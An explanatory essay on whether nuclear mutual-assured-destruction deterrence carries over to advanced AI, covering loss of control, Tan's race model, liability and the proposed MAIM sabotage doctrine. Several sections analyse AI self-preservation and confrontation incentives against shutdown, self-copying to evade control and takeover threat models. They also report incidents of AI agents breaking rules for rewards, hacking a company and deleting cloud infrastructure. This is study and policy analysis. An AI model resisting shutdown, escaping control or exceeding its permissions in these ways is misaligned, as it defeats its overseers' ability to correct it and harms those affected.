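# Why mutual-destruction deterrence may not carry over to AI, and whether a shared loss could replace it

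## How nuclear deterrence works, and what losing control of an AI means

Mutual assured destruction (MAD) is a standoff in which each of two nuclear powers can destroy the other even after being struck first, so neither gains by attacking. It is a common explanation of why the United States and the Soviet Union never went to war with each other. Governments and researchers now ask whether something similar could keep states from building dangerous artificial intelligence. The comparison is awkward because nuclear deterrence is aimed at a government that might decide to attack, whereas an AI system that escapes its developers' control could harm every country without any government choosing to do so. Some writers conclude that rivals could cooperate on AI safety because they would all lose together. Others reply that AI is also a weapon that one state may well be able to control and use, which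 gives every state a reason to race.

The name "Mutual Assured Destruction" (MAD) began as a criticism. Robert McNamara, US Defense Secretary in the 1960s, had introduced a nuclear posture called "Assured Destruction". Donald Brennan of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, intensely disliked it and added "Mutual" in a 1969 newspaper article to make the point that neither country would survive, according to *In the Shadow of MAD* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2001). According to a retrospective from the Arms Control Association, fear of a third world war helped prevent one, but exactly how deterrence worked was often hard to explain, and historians can point to moments when catastrophe came very close.

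### From first strike to retaliation

Suppose country A considers a surprise nuclear attack on country B. A's planners would aim mainly at B's bombers, missiles and submarines rather than its cities, because B would use those forces to retaliate. For B to retaliate, some of them must survive. B's leaders must then recognise the attack, decide to respond, and get the order to the surviving forces, which must reach A's territory and destroy targets there. If A's leaders expect all of this to happen, they hold back because the attack would gain them nothing worth having. B's leaders reason the same way about A. Strategists use the term "second-strike capability" for forces that can survive a first attack and retaliate.

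Nuclear deterrence depends on each side being able to retaliate after being struck first, which was less obvious in the 1950s than it seems now. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960) argues that a balance in which either side can obliterate the other is stable only if both can do so no matter who strikes first. In the book's example of a gunfight, the revolver made it possible for either man to kill the other but did not assure that both would die. Each therefore had an advantage in drawing first, and each had to fear that the other would draw out of the same fear. If both could count on living long enough to shoot back with steady aim, neither would have much reason to draw first.

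Owning a few terrible weapons is therefore not enough. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1958) disputed a commentator's claim that ten hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would deter an enemy with ten thousand missiles. He put the chance of one of them surviving the attack on it at about one in a million, even if the bombers were kept in extremely strong shelters at ten different places. He listed six hurdles for a retaliatory force, and an enemy can look for the one where the force is weakest. The force must operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, make and communicate the decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through the air defences, and destroy its target despite shelters and evacuation.

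When both sides' forces do clear these hurdles, neither has reason to attack. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, explains that neither can fend off an attack, but the victim would destroy the attacker in turn. Both sides can therefore be secure at the same time, which is unusual, since one state's weapons normally frighten its neighbours. Neither has to match every addition to the other's arsenal, and neither gains by striking first in a crisis. Size also matters less. The political scientist James Fearon, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, gives the example of North Korea, which has about 2 percent of China's population and a tiny economy, but whose nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. States still come into conflict, but Fearon compares this to an auction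 in which they bid by running risks of nuclear war, rather than a wrestling match that the stronger party wins.

### What the threat depends on

This reasoning depends on six conditions: each side's forces can survive an attack, each side can roughly count the other's arsenal, the victim can identify the attacker, the attack is deliberate, leaders value survival, and they have time to decide.

Counting missiles matters because a defender's ability to retaliate after an attack depends partly on how many each side has. Schelling works through a case in which the defender needs 100 missiles left to retaliate, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one of the defender's. If the defender has 200 missiles, the attacker must fire one at each, and so needs 200 or slightly more. If the defender has 400, the attacker must destroy three-quarters of them, which takes two shots per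 target and more than 800 missiles. If the defender has 800, the attacker needs three shots per target, or more than 2,400 missiles. An attacker facing N missiles needs roughly N × log₂(N/100), so the number needed grows faster than the defender's arsenal. When both sides have many missiles, a state can miscount its rival's somewhat, or fall a little behind, without panic, but when they have few, a hidden stock could be decisive. Schelling called the model greatly simplified and did not offer it as a strong argument for arms races, but it explains why the superpowers cared so much about inspection.

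The two governments wrote some of this down in the *Soviet-United States Joint Statement* (1990, George H.W. Bush Presidential Library). They agreed to seek further reductions that would remove incentives for a first strike and favour highly survivable weapons. They also wanted fewer warheads on each missile, since a missile carrying many is a tempting target. Each side would tell the other every year what changes it planned in its numbers of strategic weapons, and they would check compliance through their own surveillance, cooperative measures and on-site inspections. The statement was a programme for later negotiations, not a treaty, though *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) calls it the only formal agreement on strategic stability to date.

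A threat to punish also depends on knowing who attacked. In a large missile attack between two superpowers, there would be little doubt about who had fired. But Karl Mueller argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that the culprit behind a cyberattack, sabotage or assassination may stay hidden, and that a state that expects to stay hidden has less to fear from retaliation. Schelling worried about a related case, in which a third party tries to start a war between two others.

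Deterrence requires that the leaders it targets care about what they would lose. Schelling compared the balance of terror to the old practice of exchanging hostages, in which rulers who did not trust each other handed people over to guarantee their promises. Missiles let each government hold the other's population hostage without moving anyone. This does not deter a ruler who does not mind losing the hostages, and strategists have argued since the start of the nuclear age about how far to plan for such a ruler.

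Choice and time are harder to separate. Retaliation is meant to influence a decision, but a war can begin without anybody deciding on one in advance. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), Schelling examined how a small initial chance of attack might grow as each side comes to fear what the other fears. He later discussed a scenario from the Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko in which meteors or electronic interference appear on radar screens, bombers take off on both sides, the two fleets notice each other over the Arctic, and each concludes that the attack is real. Each government would then need a way to prove within a few hours, at best, that it is not attacking, and harsher threats would not help. Survivable forces ease the problem because a government that is sure it can retaliate later does not have to act immediately on an ambiguous signal.

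Something like this nearly happened during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when a local Soviet officer shot down an American U-2 spy plane against Moscow's wishes. Jervis writes in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* that this incident convinced President Kennedy that the situation was too dangerous to let continue. In his account, both governments worried less about any particular move by the other side than about where they might both end up.

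### Punishment and denial

MAD is a form of deterrence by punishment, which discourages an act by threatening harm in response, as a prison sentence does for burglary. Deterrence by denial makes the act unlikely to succeed, as a good lock does. Denial has generally looked hopeless against nuclear weapons, at least for cities, so the defences worth having were those that protected the weapons needed for retaliation. Schelling found even a 50% chance of saving Chicago from a very large bomb a discouraging prospect for an air defence. But a defence that reliably saved a large part of the American bomber and missile force might be more than enough, because the surviving forces could inflict prohibitive damage in return.

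Mueller applies the same distinction to attacks on AI facilities. A state can harden and conceal its facilities (denial) or threaten to retaliate (punishment). He adds a third option, reassuring the rival, for instance through openness or by sharing technology. Unlike punishment, denial does not require a culprit, just as a flood wall works against a river that nobody can threaten.

### Losing control of an AI, and using one

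Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. For example, a system that a company trained to find software flaws might copy itself onto outside computers, break into the networks that run an electricity grid and shut the grid down, with the engineers' commands to stop having no effect. Controlled use means that a state directs an AI system against others and the system does what the state intends. A military command might use the same software to shut down the same grid, and restore power when it chose. People without power might not notice any difference, but the difference matters for deterrence because only the military command made a choice that a threat could have influenced.

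Nobody has shown how likely loss of control is with much more capable systems. Katzke and Futerman take no position on the odds, but they describe several ways it could happen. Developers may specify a system's goals badly. Even if they choose the goals well, training may leave the system with an inaccurate version of them. A capable enough system might also seek power because power is useful for many goals, including harmless ones. Experts disagree about how hard these problems are.

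Much of the debate concerns superintelligence, which *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A single system that outperformed the best human specialists in weapons design, code-breaking and diplomacy would be a clear example, unlike a program that only beats everyone at chess. Since 2026, US officials have also used "super intelligence" much more loosely, to mean AI in general.

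A decisive advantage is a lead large enough to overcome a rival's defences, including its nuclear deterrent. Hendrycks and colleagues separate it from a lesser dominance, in which a state could, for example, wreck a rival's infrastructure by cyberattack but would still have to fear its missiles. One of their examples of a greater advantage is a "transparent ocean", in which AI-assisted sensors locate every nuclear submarine. A state that could find and sink all of its rival's submarines, and also find its missiles and bombers, would have taken away the rival's second strike. Fearon doubts that AI could deliver this, because it would need either a disarming first strike or a near-perfect defence. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right in an operation nobody can rehearse, and the rival could respond with decoys and new ways of delivering bombs.

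Hendrycks and colleagues think that an advanced AI project threatens rival states whether its makers keep control of the AI or lose it. To address both dangers, they propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter rivals from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage their projects. But the two dangers give the state running the project different incentives, because it may gain a great deal if it keeps control and may suffer along with everyone else if it doesn't.

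### The stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma

Whether rivals can restrain themselves depends partly on how each ranks the possible outcomes. Two stories from game theory illustrate the main rankings.

The trust dilemma, or stag hunt, goes back to Rousseau. A group of hunters surrounds a stag. If they all stay at their posts, they catch it and eat well, but if one runs off after a rabbit, he gets the rabbit and the rest get nothing. Every hunter prefers a share of the stag, so none wants to desert companions he trusts. In Jervis's arms version, each state likes mutual disarmament best, then keeping its own weapons while others disarm, then a general arms race, and likes being disarmed among armed neighbours least. Cooperation can still fail if a hunter misunderstands the situation, cannot resist a rabbit, or suspects one of the others. If he voices the suspicion, he gives everyone else a reason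 to leave. A starving man may chase the rabbit even among friends, because he cannot risk being the one who ends up with nothing.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each state would most like to stay armed while its rival disarms, and mutual disarmament is its second choice. Arming is the better choice whatever the rival does, because it gives a state superiority over a disarmed rival and keeps it from being helpless against an armed one. So both arm, though both would prefer mutual disarmament to an arms race. Trust does not help in a single round, because a state that is certain its rival will disarm will take advantage by staying armed. Cooperation becomes possible if the game repeats indefinitely.

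Governments sometimes reason in this way. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 on railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built a line, it would gain a defensive advantage. If only Russia built one, Russia would gain an offensive advantage. If both built, the lines would cancel out and Britain would have wasted a good deal of money. The memorandum recommended building, without mentioning the possibility that neither country would build.

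In either game, Jervis argues, cooperation becomes more likely if mutual restraint brings greater benefits, if being cheated does less harm, if cheating brings a smaller gain, if both sides cheating does more harm, or if each side grows more confident that the other will hold back. The threat of nuclear retaliation mostly reduces the gain from cheating, since a surprise attack is worth little to a government that will lose its own cities within hours. The threat only matters if the government was considering an attack. Washington and Moscow seem to have understood this limit. In their 1990 statement, they treated war through accident, miscalculation, terrorism or "unexpected technological breakthrough" as a separate problem, and promised to address it with confidence-building and predictability rather than further threats.

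States might also be restrained by the prospect of a common loss, meaning harm that falls on all of them, including the one that caused it, without anyone retaliating. A runaway AI that disabled power grids everywhere would be an example. Jervis observes that both sides can lose a war, even if perhaps only one can win it. The Cuban crisis suggests that the prospect of losing together can sober governments, although the danger there came from a confrontation that both sides could see and call off. If no one chooses the catastrophe, what does a threat of retaliation restrain, and can the prospect of a common loss restrain states instead?

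## Why a threat of retaliation may not restrain AI

A threat of retaliation works on people who are deciding whether to act, so its value against AI depends on who, if anyone, chose to cause the harm. An AI system might shut down an electricity grid on a foreign army's orders, or because a company had lost control of it. A terrorist group might also cause the blackout with a stolen model, a file of numbers produced by training an AI that anyone with enough computing power can run. Terrorists choose to attack, as an army does, but they may have no country that retaliation could destroy.

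Nuclear deterrence carries over most easily to the army. A government that orders an attack wants to survive it, and a nuclear-armed victim still has its missiles unless AI has disarmed it first. The victim could credibly threaten to launch them over an attack that killed millions, though such a threat would be hard to believe over a single blackout.

### An accident that nobody chose

A developer can lose control of an AI system without any leader having decided that an attack is worthwhile. A rival's threat could at most influence an earlier decision, such as whether to build the system or how long to test it. But the government making that decision already stands to lose from a mistake. Suppose officials believe that a project has a one-in-twenty chance of destroying their own country, and go ahead anyway. A rival's threat to destroy the country if the project goes wrong would give them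 no new reason to stop, because they already expect that failure to destroy it.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, puts a version of this argument into algebra. Two states race to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the cognitive work humans do. Deploying it costs I. With probability π the system is safe and creates value V, of which the state that held back gets a share S. Otherwise it causes a catastrophe that costs each state D. The expected payoffs are:

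- for the state that deploys: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- for the state that waits: SπV − (1 − π)D

The catastrophe term, (1 − π)D, appears in both payoffs, so it cancels when a state compares them. Deploying is therefore better whenever V exceeds I / ((1 − 2S)π), no matter how bad the catastrophe would be.

In Tan's nuclear version, π is the chance that a first strike disarms the enemy, and a state that waits survives with a payoff of zero. A strike is then worthwhile only if the prize exceeds (I + (1 − π)D) / π, which rises with D. With I = 1, π = ½ and S = 0, raising D from 10 to 100 raises the prize needed to justify a nuclear strike from 12 to 102, while the prize needed to justify deploying the AI stays at 2. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, makes the same argument for general readers and calls mutually assured destruction "merely a baseline condition" of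 such a race.

Tan assumes that a state that refrains from a nuclear strike remains at peace, whereas a state that holds back its AI sees its rival deploy an equally dangerous one. Much of the argument depends on this assumption. If holding back gave even a moderate chance that neither side would deploy, D would return to the comparison, and a worse catastrophe would again be a reason for caution. Tan says that the model describes a race already under way, in which each side takes the other's acceleration for granted. In such a race, a state expects to suffer the loss whatever it does, so neither the loss nor a threat to inflict it again can change its choice.

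### Could an AI be deterred?

If no government chose to cause the harm, a threat might be aimed at the AI instead. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, written at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) doubt that this would work. Deterrence requires an adversary that can perceive threats, weigh consequences and change its behaviour to avoid punishment, and they think a highly capable AI outside human control is unlikely to respond this way. Sanctions, lawsuits and even bombs might have little effect on an AI that could copy itself and secure its own computing power or energy.

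An AI that can plan an attack on a power grid can probably foresee that people will try to switch it off. Whether that threat restrains it depends more on its goals. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to prevent a shutdown, because it could not pursue the goal afterwards. People could therefore threaten to shut it down. But the AI might also spread copies of itself across the internet, as a computer virus does. If it cared about its goal rather than about any particular copy, it would lose little if somebody destroyed one data centre.

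A threat also works only if its target is better off complying. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models an AI that can either comply, and risk being shut down anyway, or confront people, at some loss to itself. In this model, a short-sighted AI complies even when the risk of shutdown is considerable, but an AI that values the future almost as much as the present may confront people even when that risk is tiny and the loss from confrontation is large.

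The more an AI values future rewards, the more reason it has to resist shutdown. Suppose an AI receives one unit of reward a day. If it values each day's reward half as much as the previous day's, its whole future is worth 2 units, and a 5% chance of shutdown lowers that by 0.1. If it values each day's reward only a thousandth less than the previous day's, its future is worth 1,000 units, and the same chance of shutdown lowers that by 50. If the AI had to lose 10 units in a confrontation to remove the risk, the confrontation would be worthwhile only for the more patient AI. People can therefore discourage resistance by increasing what the AI would lose by it, but they encourage resistance by making shutdown more likely. They will want to be able to shut down even a well-behaved AI, so they cannot easily promise not to. Rendall and colleagues foresee a security dilemma, in which people and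 AI each have reason to strike first although both would rather cooperate.

In the *Formal Analysis* model, an AI that fully shares its developers' aims never resists, so there is no need to threaten it. Threats matter, if at all, for an AI that has its own goals and still has something people can take away. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) starts from a case in which people can impose credible sanctions, then gradually weakens their position. First the AI becomes too strong for sanctions but must compete with rivals for what humans produce. Then it has no rivals, and finally it has no long-term stake in humanity's future. According to the paper, misalignment and a vast difference in strength do not guarantee catastrophe. An AI that relied on people to run its power stations, for instance, would have reason to spare them without any threat, at least until machines could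 do the work.

These arguments are theoretical, and present systems are not very reassuring. Rendall and colleagues report that some AIs already knowingly break rules to get rewards, and cite the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Generous and colleagues recommend countering rogue AI with monitoring, more secrecy about how defenders detect malicious behaviour, and specialised teams prepared in advance. These measures mostly work by preventing an AI from succeeding, so they don't depend on it fearing anything.

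### Identifying the attacker and counting its forces

A state that attacks with AI may hope to stay hidden, since a cyberattack is harder to trace than a missile. Generous and colleagues add that a biological weapon's effects might take a long time to appear, and that AI-generated disinformation could point to the wrong culprit. Investigators would also have to find out whether anyone ordered the attack. A government could falsely claim that an AI system had escaped its control, and other states might not believe it if one really had.

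Rivals will also find it hard to measure each other's strength, because AI "escapes easy counting", as Rendall and colleagues put it. Schelling could calculate how many missiles would survive an attack, but one AI model can run as a single copy or as many thousands. Tests of what a model can do are imprecise, and the most advanced systems can often distinguish a test from real use. Two states might each expect to win the same war, or one might enter a crisis without knowing that hackers had already compromised its forces. This uncertainty matters less than it may seem between nuclear powers that are sure their submarines would survive an attack. Such a state does not have to match its rival's AI, just as it did not have to match every missile. The uncertainty becomes much more important if a state begins to doubt that its submarines would survive.

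### Stolen models and groups without a country

Unlike a stolen missile, a copied AI model remains in its owner's possession, so the owner may not notice the theft. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who expect espionage to make any lead in AI short-lived. They also quote a suggestion that a superintelligent system might send its own code and engineering instructions to foreign governments to gain their help.

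Governments have faced a similar problem with nuclear terrorism, because a terrorist group may have no cities to lose. They have therefore tried to deter whoever might arm such a group. Litwak notes in *Deterring Nuclear Terrorism* that Iran could have given chemical or biological weapons to Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group it supports, but did not. He attributes this to a realistic fear of devastating retaliation by the United States or Israel. The same fear might keep a government from giving a dangerous AI model to a militia.

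But groups can get weapons without a willing sponsor. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press found it implausible that a state would deliberately give terrorists a nuclear weapon. A commentary from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation called that finding fairly obvious and argued that theft was a much more viable threat. Threatening sponsors does not stop a group that steals a model or downloads a published one. According to Generous and colleagues, freely available models are not far behind those of the leading companies. They see no sign so far that AI lets small groups seriously threaten a nation's survival, but they have found no satisfactory answer if that changes. They discuss safeguards built into models, stronger efforts to stop weapons from spreading, and rapid countermeasures against chemical and biological attack, but are unsure how well any of these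 would work.

### Less time to decide

Nuclear planners worried that they would have only hours or minutes to interpret a radar screen, and AI could shorten that time further. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to speed up the automation of warfare, which might tempt some governments to let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Several countries have given assurances that they will not, but the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating the decision. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) warns that an AI responsible for deterrence could mistake ambiguous signals for threats and escalate a conflict faster than people could follow.

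Attacks by non-state groups can also lead states to misread events. Hayes argues in *Non-state terrorism and inadvertent nuclear war* that after a terrorist nuclear attack, each nuclear state would act partly on its guess about how the others would interpret its moves, and could guess wrong. Leaders would face the same problem after an unexplained AI attack. If they had promised swift retaliation, they would have less time to find out that no government was behind it.

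Some harm from AI might come too slowly for retaliation. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists five catastrophic risks from AI. Three are takeover, misuse and preventive war. The other two are a series of disruptions that wears society down until it collapses, and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems that each do what their users intend. Neither of these two would involve an attack or a particular moment at which anyone could retaliate.

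### Punishing negligence

Defenders of deterrence have a good reply to the argument about accidents. An accident may result from someone's choice to skip a test, ignore a warning or leave a model badly guarded, and a threat could be aimed at that choice.

*Deterrence of Nuclear Terror* (2011) proposes such a threat for nuclear weapons. If terrorists exploded a bomb and the United States could trace the nuclear material to a state that had failed to secure it, the United States would retaliate against that state. It could do so even if the terrorists themselves were out of reach. Decker (2011) also wants to hold states accountable, including any that knowingly let terrorists acquire nuclear material. He relies on "fingerprints", the contaminants and other markers that investigators could use to trace the material to its source. For AI, investigators would need an equally good way to trace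 models, which thieves can alter and run anywhere.

International law gives some support to this idea. According to the humanitarian policy journal Alternatives Humanitaires (2026), a state is responsible for what its own forces do with AI, but for an armed group's actions only if it controlled the group. Even without such control, a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states, a duty that Verfassungsblog (2024) applies to autonomous weapons. States also have duties of due diligence, meaning reasonable care to prevent harm, which Coco and Dias (2023), in *'Handle with Care'*, extend to AI. How much care a state owes depends partly on its knowledge of the risk, its capacity to act, its control over the source and the severity of the possible harm (Besson, 2023, *Due diligence in international law*). On that basis, a government with leading AI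 companies on its territory would owe a good deal of care. For military AI, *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* extends responsibility back to failures during development and acquisition.

Proving a case would be harder. International Law Blog's *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) separates the question of whether the harm would have occurred without the state's conduct from the question of whether the link was direct and foreseeable enough to hold the state responsible. For the blackout, the victim might have to show that a proper test would have caught the fault and that the government should have known the company was skipping it. Even a careful developer might have an accident. The United Nations body that drafts rules of international law has treated harm from lawful activities as a separate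 subject since 1978, and in 2006 it completed draft principles on how to share the losses. Tran's *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) finds that the arrangements for compensating cross-border AI harm are underdeveloped. Nuclear weapons offer no ready model either. Fordham International Law Journal's *Nuclear Weapons Liability Under Tort Law* describes their accidental detonation as virtually unregulated.

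### Small accidents and extreme ones

A threat to punish negligence is most believable when the accident is small. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes how, in December 2025, an AI agent called Kiro inadvertently deleted and rewrote part of Amazon's cloud-computing service, causing a regional outage of more than 13 hours. If a similar mistake disabled hospitals in a neighbouring country, that country could demand compensation, impose sanctions or ban the developer's products. The developer and its government would still exist to be punished. Threatening nuclear retaliation for such an accident would be absurd, and also dangerous if the careless state had nuclear weapons.

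A penalty of this kind does not cancel out in Tan's model, because it falls only on the state that deploys. If that state must pay a penalty P when its system proves unsafe, deploying is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds (I + (1 − π)P) / ((1 − 2S)π). With the earlier numbers and D = 10, a penalty of 20 raises the threshold from 2 to 22. A planner who counted both states' losses would set the same threshold, so Tan proposes a penalty of twice D, though smaller penalties would still help. He concedes that no company or state could put up the full sum for a global catastrophe, and says the mechanism works best for severe accidents that people survive, such as the failure of critical infrastructure.

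After an extreme accident, retaliation comes too late. There may be nobody left to punish or to carry out the punishment, and any survivors would probably need help from the careless state's engineers more than they needed revenge. Tan proposes that developers post money before deployment and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate, whether or not any harm follows. Since a developer cannot know whether a failure would be survivable, Tan expects this to discourage both survivable and unsurvivable failures. But he assumes an authority that can make rival powers hand over the money, and he accepts that a state might still consider the forfeit worth paying for total dominance.

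Threats of punishment could also encourage governments to hide accidents. If officials discover that an AI system has copied itself onto foreign computers, a quick warning would let other governments look for the copies and repair the software flaws it exploits. But if the warning also amounts to a confession that brings sanctions or worse, the officials may stay silent and hope to recover the system themselves, or that investigators blame someone else. The temptation would be strongest in the first hours, when a warning would help most. Governments could reduce it by punishing late disclosure much more heavily than the accident itself, or by penalising skipped safety checks before anything goes wrong. No one knows how well this would work between rivals who distrust each other's explanations.

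### Which parts of deterrence carry over

Retaliation remains a serious threat to a government that might attack with AI, and a weaker one to sponsors of armed groups and to careless developers. The six conditions behind nuclear deterrence hold up unevenly:

| Condition | A state attacks with AI | A developer loses control | A non-state group attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attack is deliberate | Yes | No, though someone may have chosen to take the risk | Yes |
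| Those facing the threat value survival | Usually | The government does, but it already faces the loss; the AI may not | Uncertain for the group, usually true of a state sponsor |
| The victim can identify the culprit | Less surely than with missiles | Only by also telling an accident from an attack | With difficulty, especially if the group stole the model |
| The victim can still retaliate | Yes, unless AI has disarmed it | After a small accident, but perhaps not after an extreme one | Yes, but it may find no target |
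| Each side can count the other's forces | Missiles roughly, AI poorly | Of little help, since no one planned an attack | No |
| Leaders have time to decide | Perhaps less than with missiles | Possibly very little | Possibly, but rival states may misread each other |

The threat of retaliation is least effective against the accident that would do the most damage. A threat could affect that accident only by changing what happens before the AI system is finished, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues want states to threaten to sabotage the project instead of waiting to retaliate.

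## The case for deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A government that expected its rivals to disable an AI project would have less reason to start it.

### Why a state might sabotage its rival

If the United States were close to superintelligence and China were well behind, Chinese leaders would have reason to stop the American project whether or not the Americans could keep control of the system. The Americans might use a system they controlled to develop weapons that overcome China's nuclear deterrent, and a system they lost control of might harm China along with everyone else. Chinese leaders would not need to work out which was more likely. An American promise to use the system peacefully would not reassure them much, since they could not enforce it and it would not cover an accident. American leaders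 would reason the same way about a Chinese project. If both governments understand this, each expects the other to sabotage any bid for dominance, so neither makes one.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend the proposal against its critics. They worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people and each generation designs the next. A country a few months ahead might use a recursion to gain a lead that nobody could close. It might also lose control of the AI systems, because people would supervise very little of the work. Since a recursion could cause either outcome, a rival that fears both can threaten to sabotage the recursion.

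The argument is much weaker if superintelligence would not bring a decisive advantage. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, estimated that China was only about six months behind the United States. They add that China could probably steal American models, and that a weaker state could protect its nuclear forces well enough to retaliate. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps and unevenly across fields, often with years of testing and manufacturing before a discovery becomes a usable advantage. If so, no single moment would force a rival to act.

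Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most leading AI companies are planning for a recursion, and that states cannot base their security on the hope that these companies are wrong. That is a good reason to take precautions, but protecting a country's submarines is also a precaution, and it would be much less likely to start a war than bombing a data centre.

### From spying to air strikes

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible responses on a ladder. A state begins by spying on its rival's project. If it dislikes what it finds, it can covertly interfere with training, perhaps leaving the developers unsure whether they made a mistake themselves. It can then escalate to open cyberattacks, then to physical strikes on data centres, and finally to attacks on targets unrelated to AI. The rival can back down at any point. According to *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence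 Research Institute (MIRI), a ladder also suits a state that is unsure whether mild measures will work, because it can try them first.

The proposal includes several measures to reduce the danger. Governments would declare in advance which steps they might take, so that a rival did not mistake a limited cyberattack for the start of a general war. They would open their projects to some inspection, so that a rival could tell a bid for superintelligence from a data centre that runs chatbots for consumers. They would also build data centres away from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people. Leaders would then find it easier to order a strike, which makes the threat more believable but also makes an attack more likely if deterrence fails.

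Hendrycks and Khoja also want governments to avoid fortifying AI projects in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. If a government moved its data centres deep under a mountain, its rivals could reasonably conclude that it intended to finish its AI project no matter what they threatened. Leaving data centres exposed has a precedent in MAD, under which the superpowers' cities were exposed and each government was more cautious as a result.

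### Acting before the project is finished

MAIM works mostly by denial, since the saboteur tries to keep its rival from completing the project. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons.

Acting early avoids some of the problems with retaliation. Developers who expect sabotage may give up even if nobody could identify the saboteur. The threat also doesn't have to deter the AI, which does not yet exist. Sabotage could also make the size of the catastrophe matter again in Tan's model, because a state that could reliably disable its rival's project would be safer if it held back.

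Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work, including forces that survive a first strike and an attacker whom the victim can identify. Launching missiles also crosses a clear line, nuclear weapons don't launch themselves, and both sides understand the arrangement. MAIM lacks or may lack each of the seven features. Hendrycks and Khoja object that this comparison judges sabotage by the standards of retaliation, and that MAD succeeded even though its assumptions did not always hold.

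Their reply works for identifying the attacker and surviving a first strike, but not for recognising the danger, which is harder under MAIM than under MAD. A state that relies on sabotage has to judge a rival's unfinished project instead of waiting for an attack, and may fear that in another month it will be too late. Mazarr therefore thinks MAIM inverts the logic of MAD, because it makes striking first part of the system.

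### What spies can see

The United States and China would have to follow each other's progress closely. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025) gives four reasons to doubt that they could. Chips, computing power and data centres are relatively easy to track, but a better algorithm may matter more. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, a model it developed with much less infrastructure than leading American companies used. Progress may also come in bursts too quick for spies to report in time. Laboratories may spread the work over many sites. Finally, a spy who can measure a rival's progress can often steal the technology too, so the rival may treat monitoring as an attempt to catch up.

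A government could misjudge a rival's AI progress in two ways. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud-computing service and wrongly conclude that it was surging ahead in AI. Or they might miss a new model design that did put China ahead. Fear of missing a real bid for superintelligence encourages officials to act on weak evidence, which produces many false alarms when real bids are rare. Suppose spies watch 20 large projects, only one of which is a real bid. They recognise a real bid 90% of the time and mistake an ordinary project for one 10% of the time. On average they will raise 0.9 correct alarms and 1.9 false ones, so about two alarms in three will be false. Arnold describes how this could get worse if each side expects the other to attack on suspicion and so decides to attack first.

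Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor information makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race to superintelligence. They argue that states racing without MAIM would be just as badly informed and would lack an agreed escalation ladder and inspections. This is fair, because frightened governments might well sabotage each other even without a declared doctrine. Still, a declared policy of sabotage could make officials readier to act on a doubtful report, and it gives every laboratory a reason to hide its work. Arnold himself thinks MAIM could work if states tracked more indicators, including algorithms and talent, and set clear thresholds for action.

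Inspections would help, but MIRI considers the plan for obtaining them circular. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to obtain inspections by threatening sabotage, yet a state may need inspections to know when sabotage is justified. It could instead threaten something unrelated to dangerous AI, but other governments would probably regard that as blackmail. The plan may not be entirely circular, since a government needs less evidence to demand an inspection than to order an air strike, and ordinary espionage might provide enough evidence to justify the demand.

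### Where to draw the line

In Hendrycks and Khoja's clearest example of a red line, a huge, fully autonomous fleet of AIs develops the next generation of AI. MIRI objects that this is about the latest point at which a rival could react. If this process produced a decisive advantage within days or weeks, spies would have to notice it and leaders would have to respond almost at once.

Companies might also approach the line so gradually that they never obviously cross it. If AI systems did a third of a company's research one year, half the next and nine-tenths the year after, a rival would struggle to say which increase justified an attack. MIRI adds that a company may approach the line without meaning to. A model trained to be a better programmer will probably also be a better AI researcher. Developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and they often make a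 model more capable after its main training. A foreign government would have to judge all this from outside the company.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence. If that turned out to be too short, states that had already agreed to inspections could move the line earlier. They also argue that the line need not be exact. Courts apply terms such as "reasonable", and American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, without specifying how destructive. Other states still seem reluctant to test that threat. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that "AGI" is too vague to work as a threshold.

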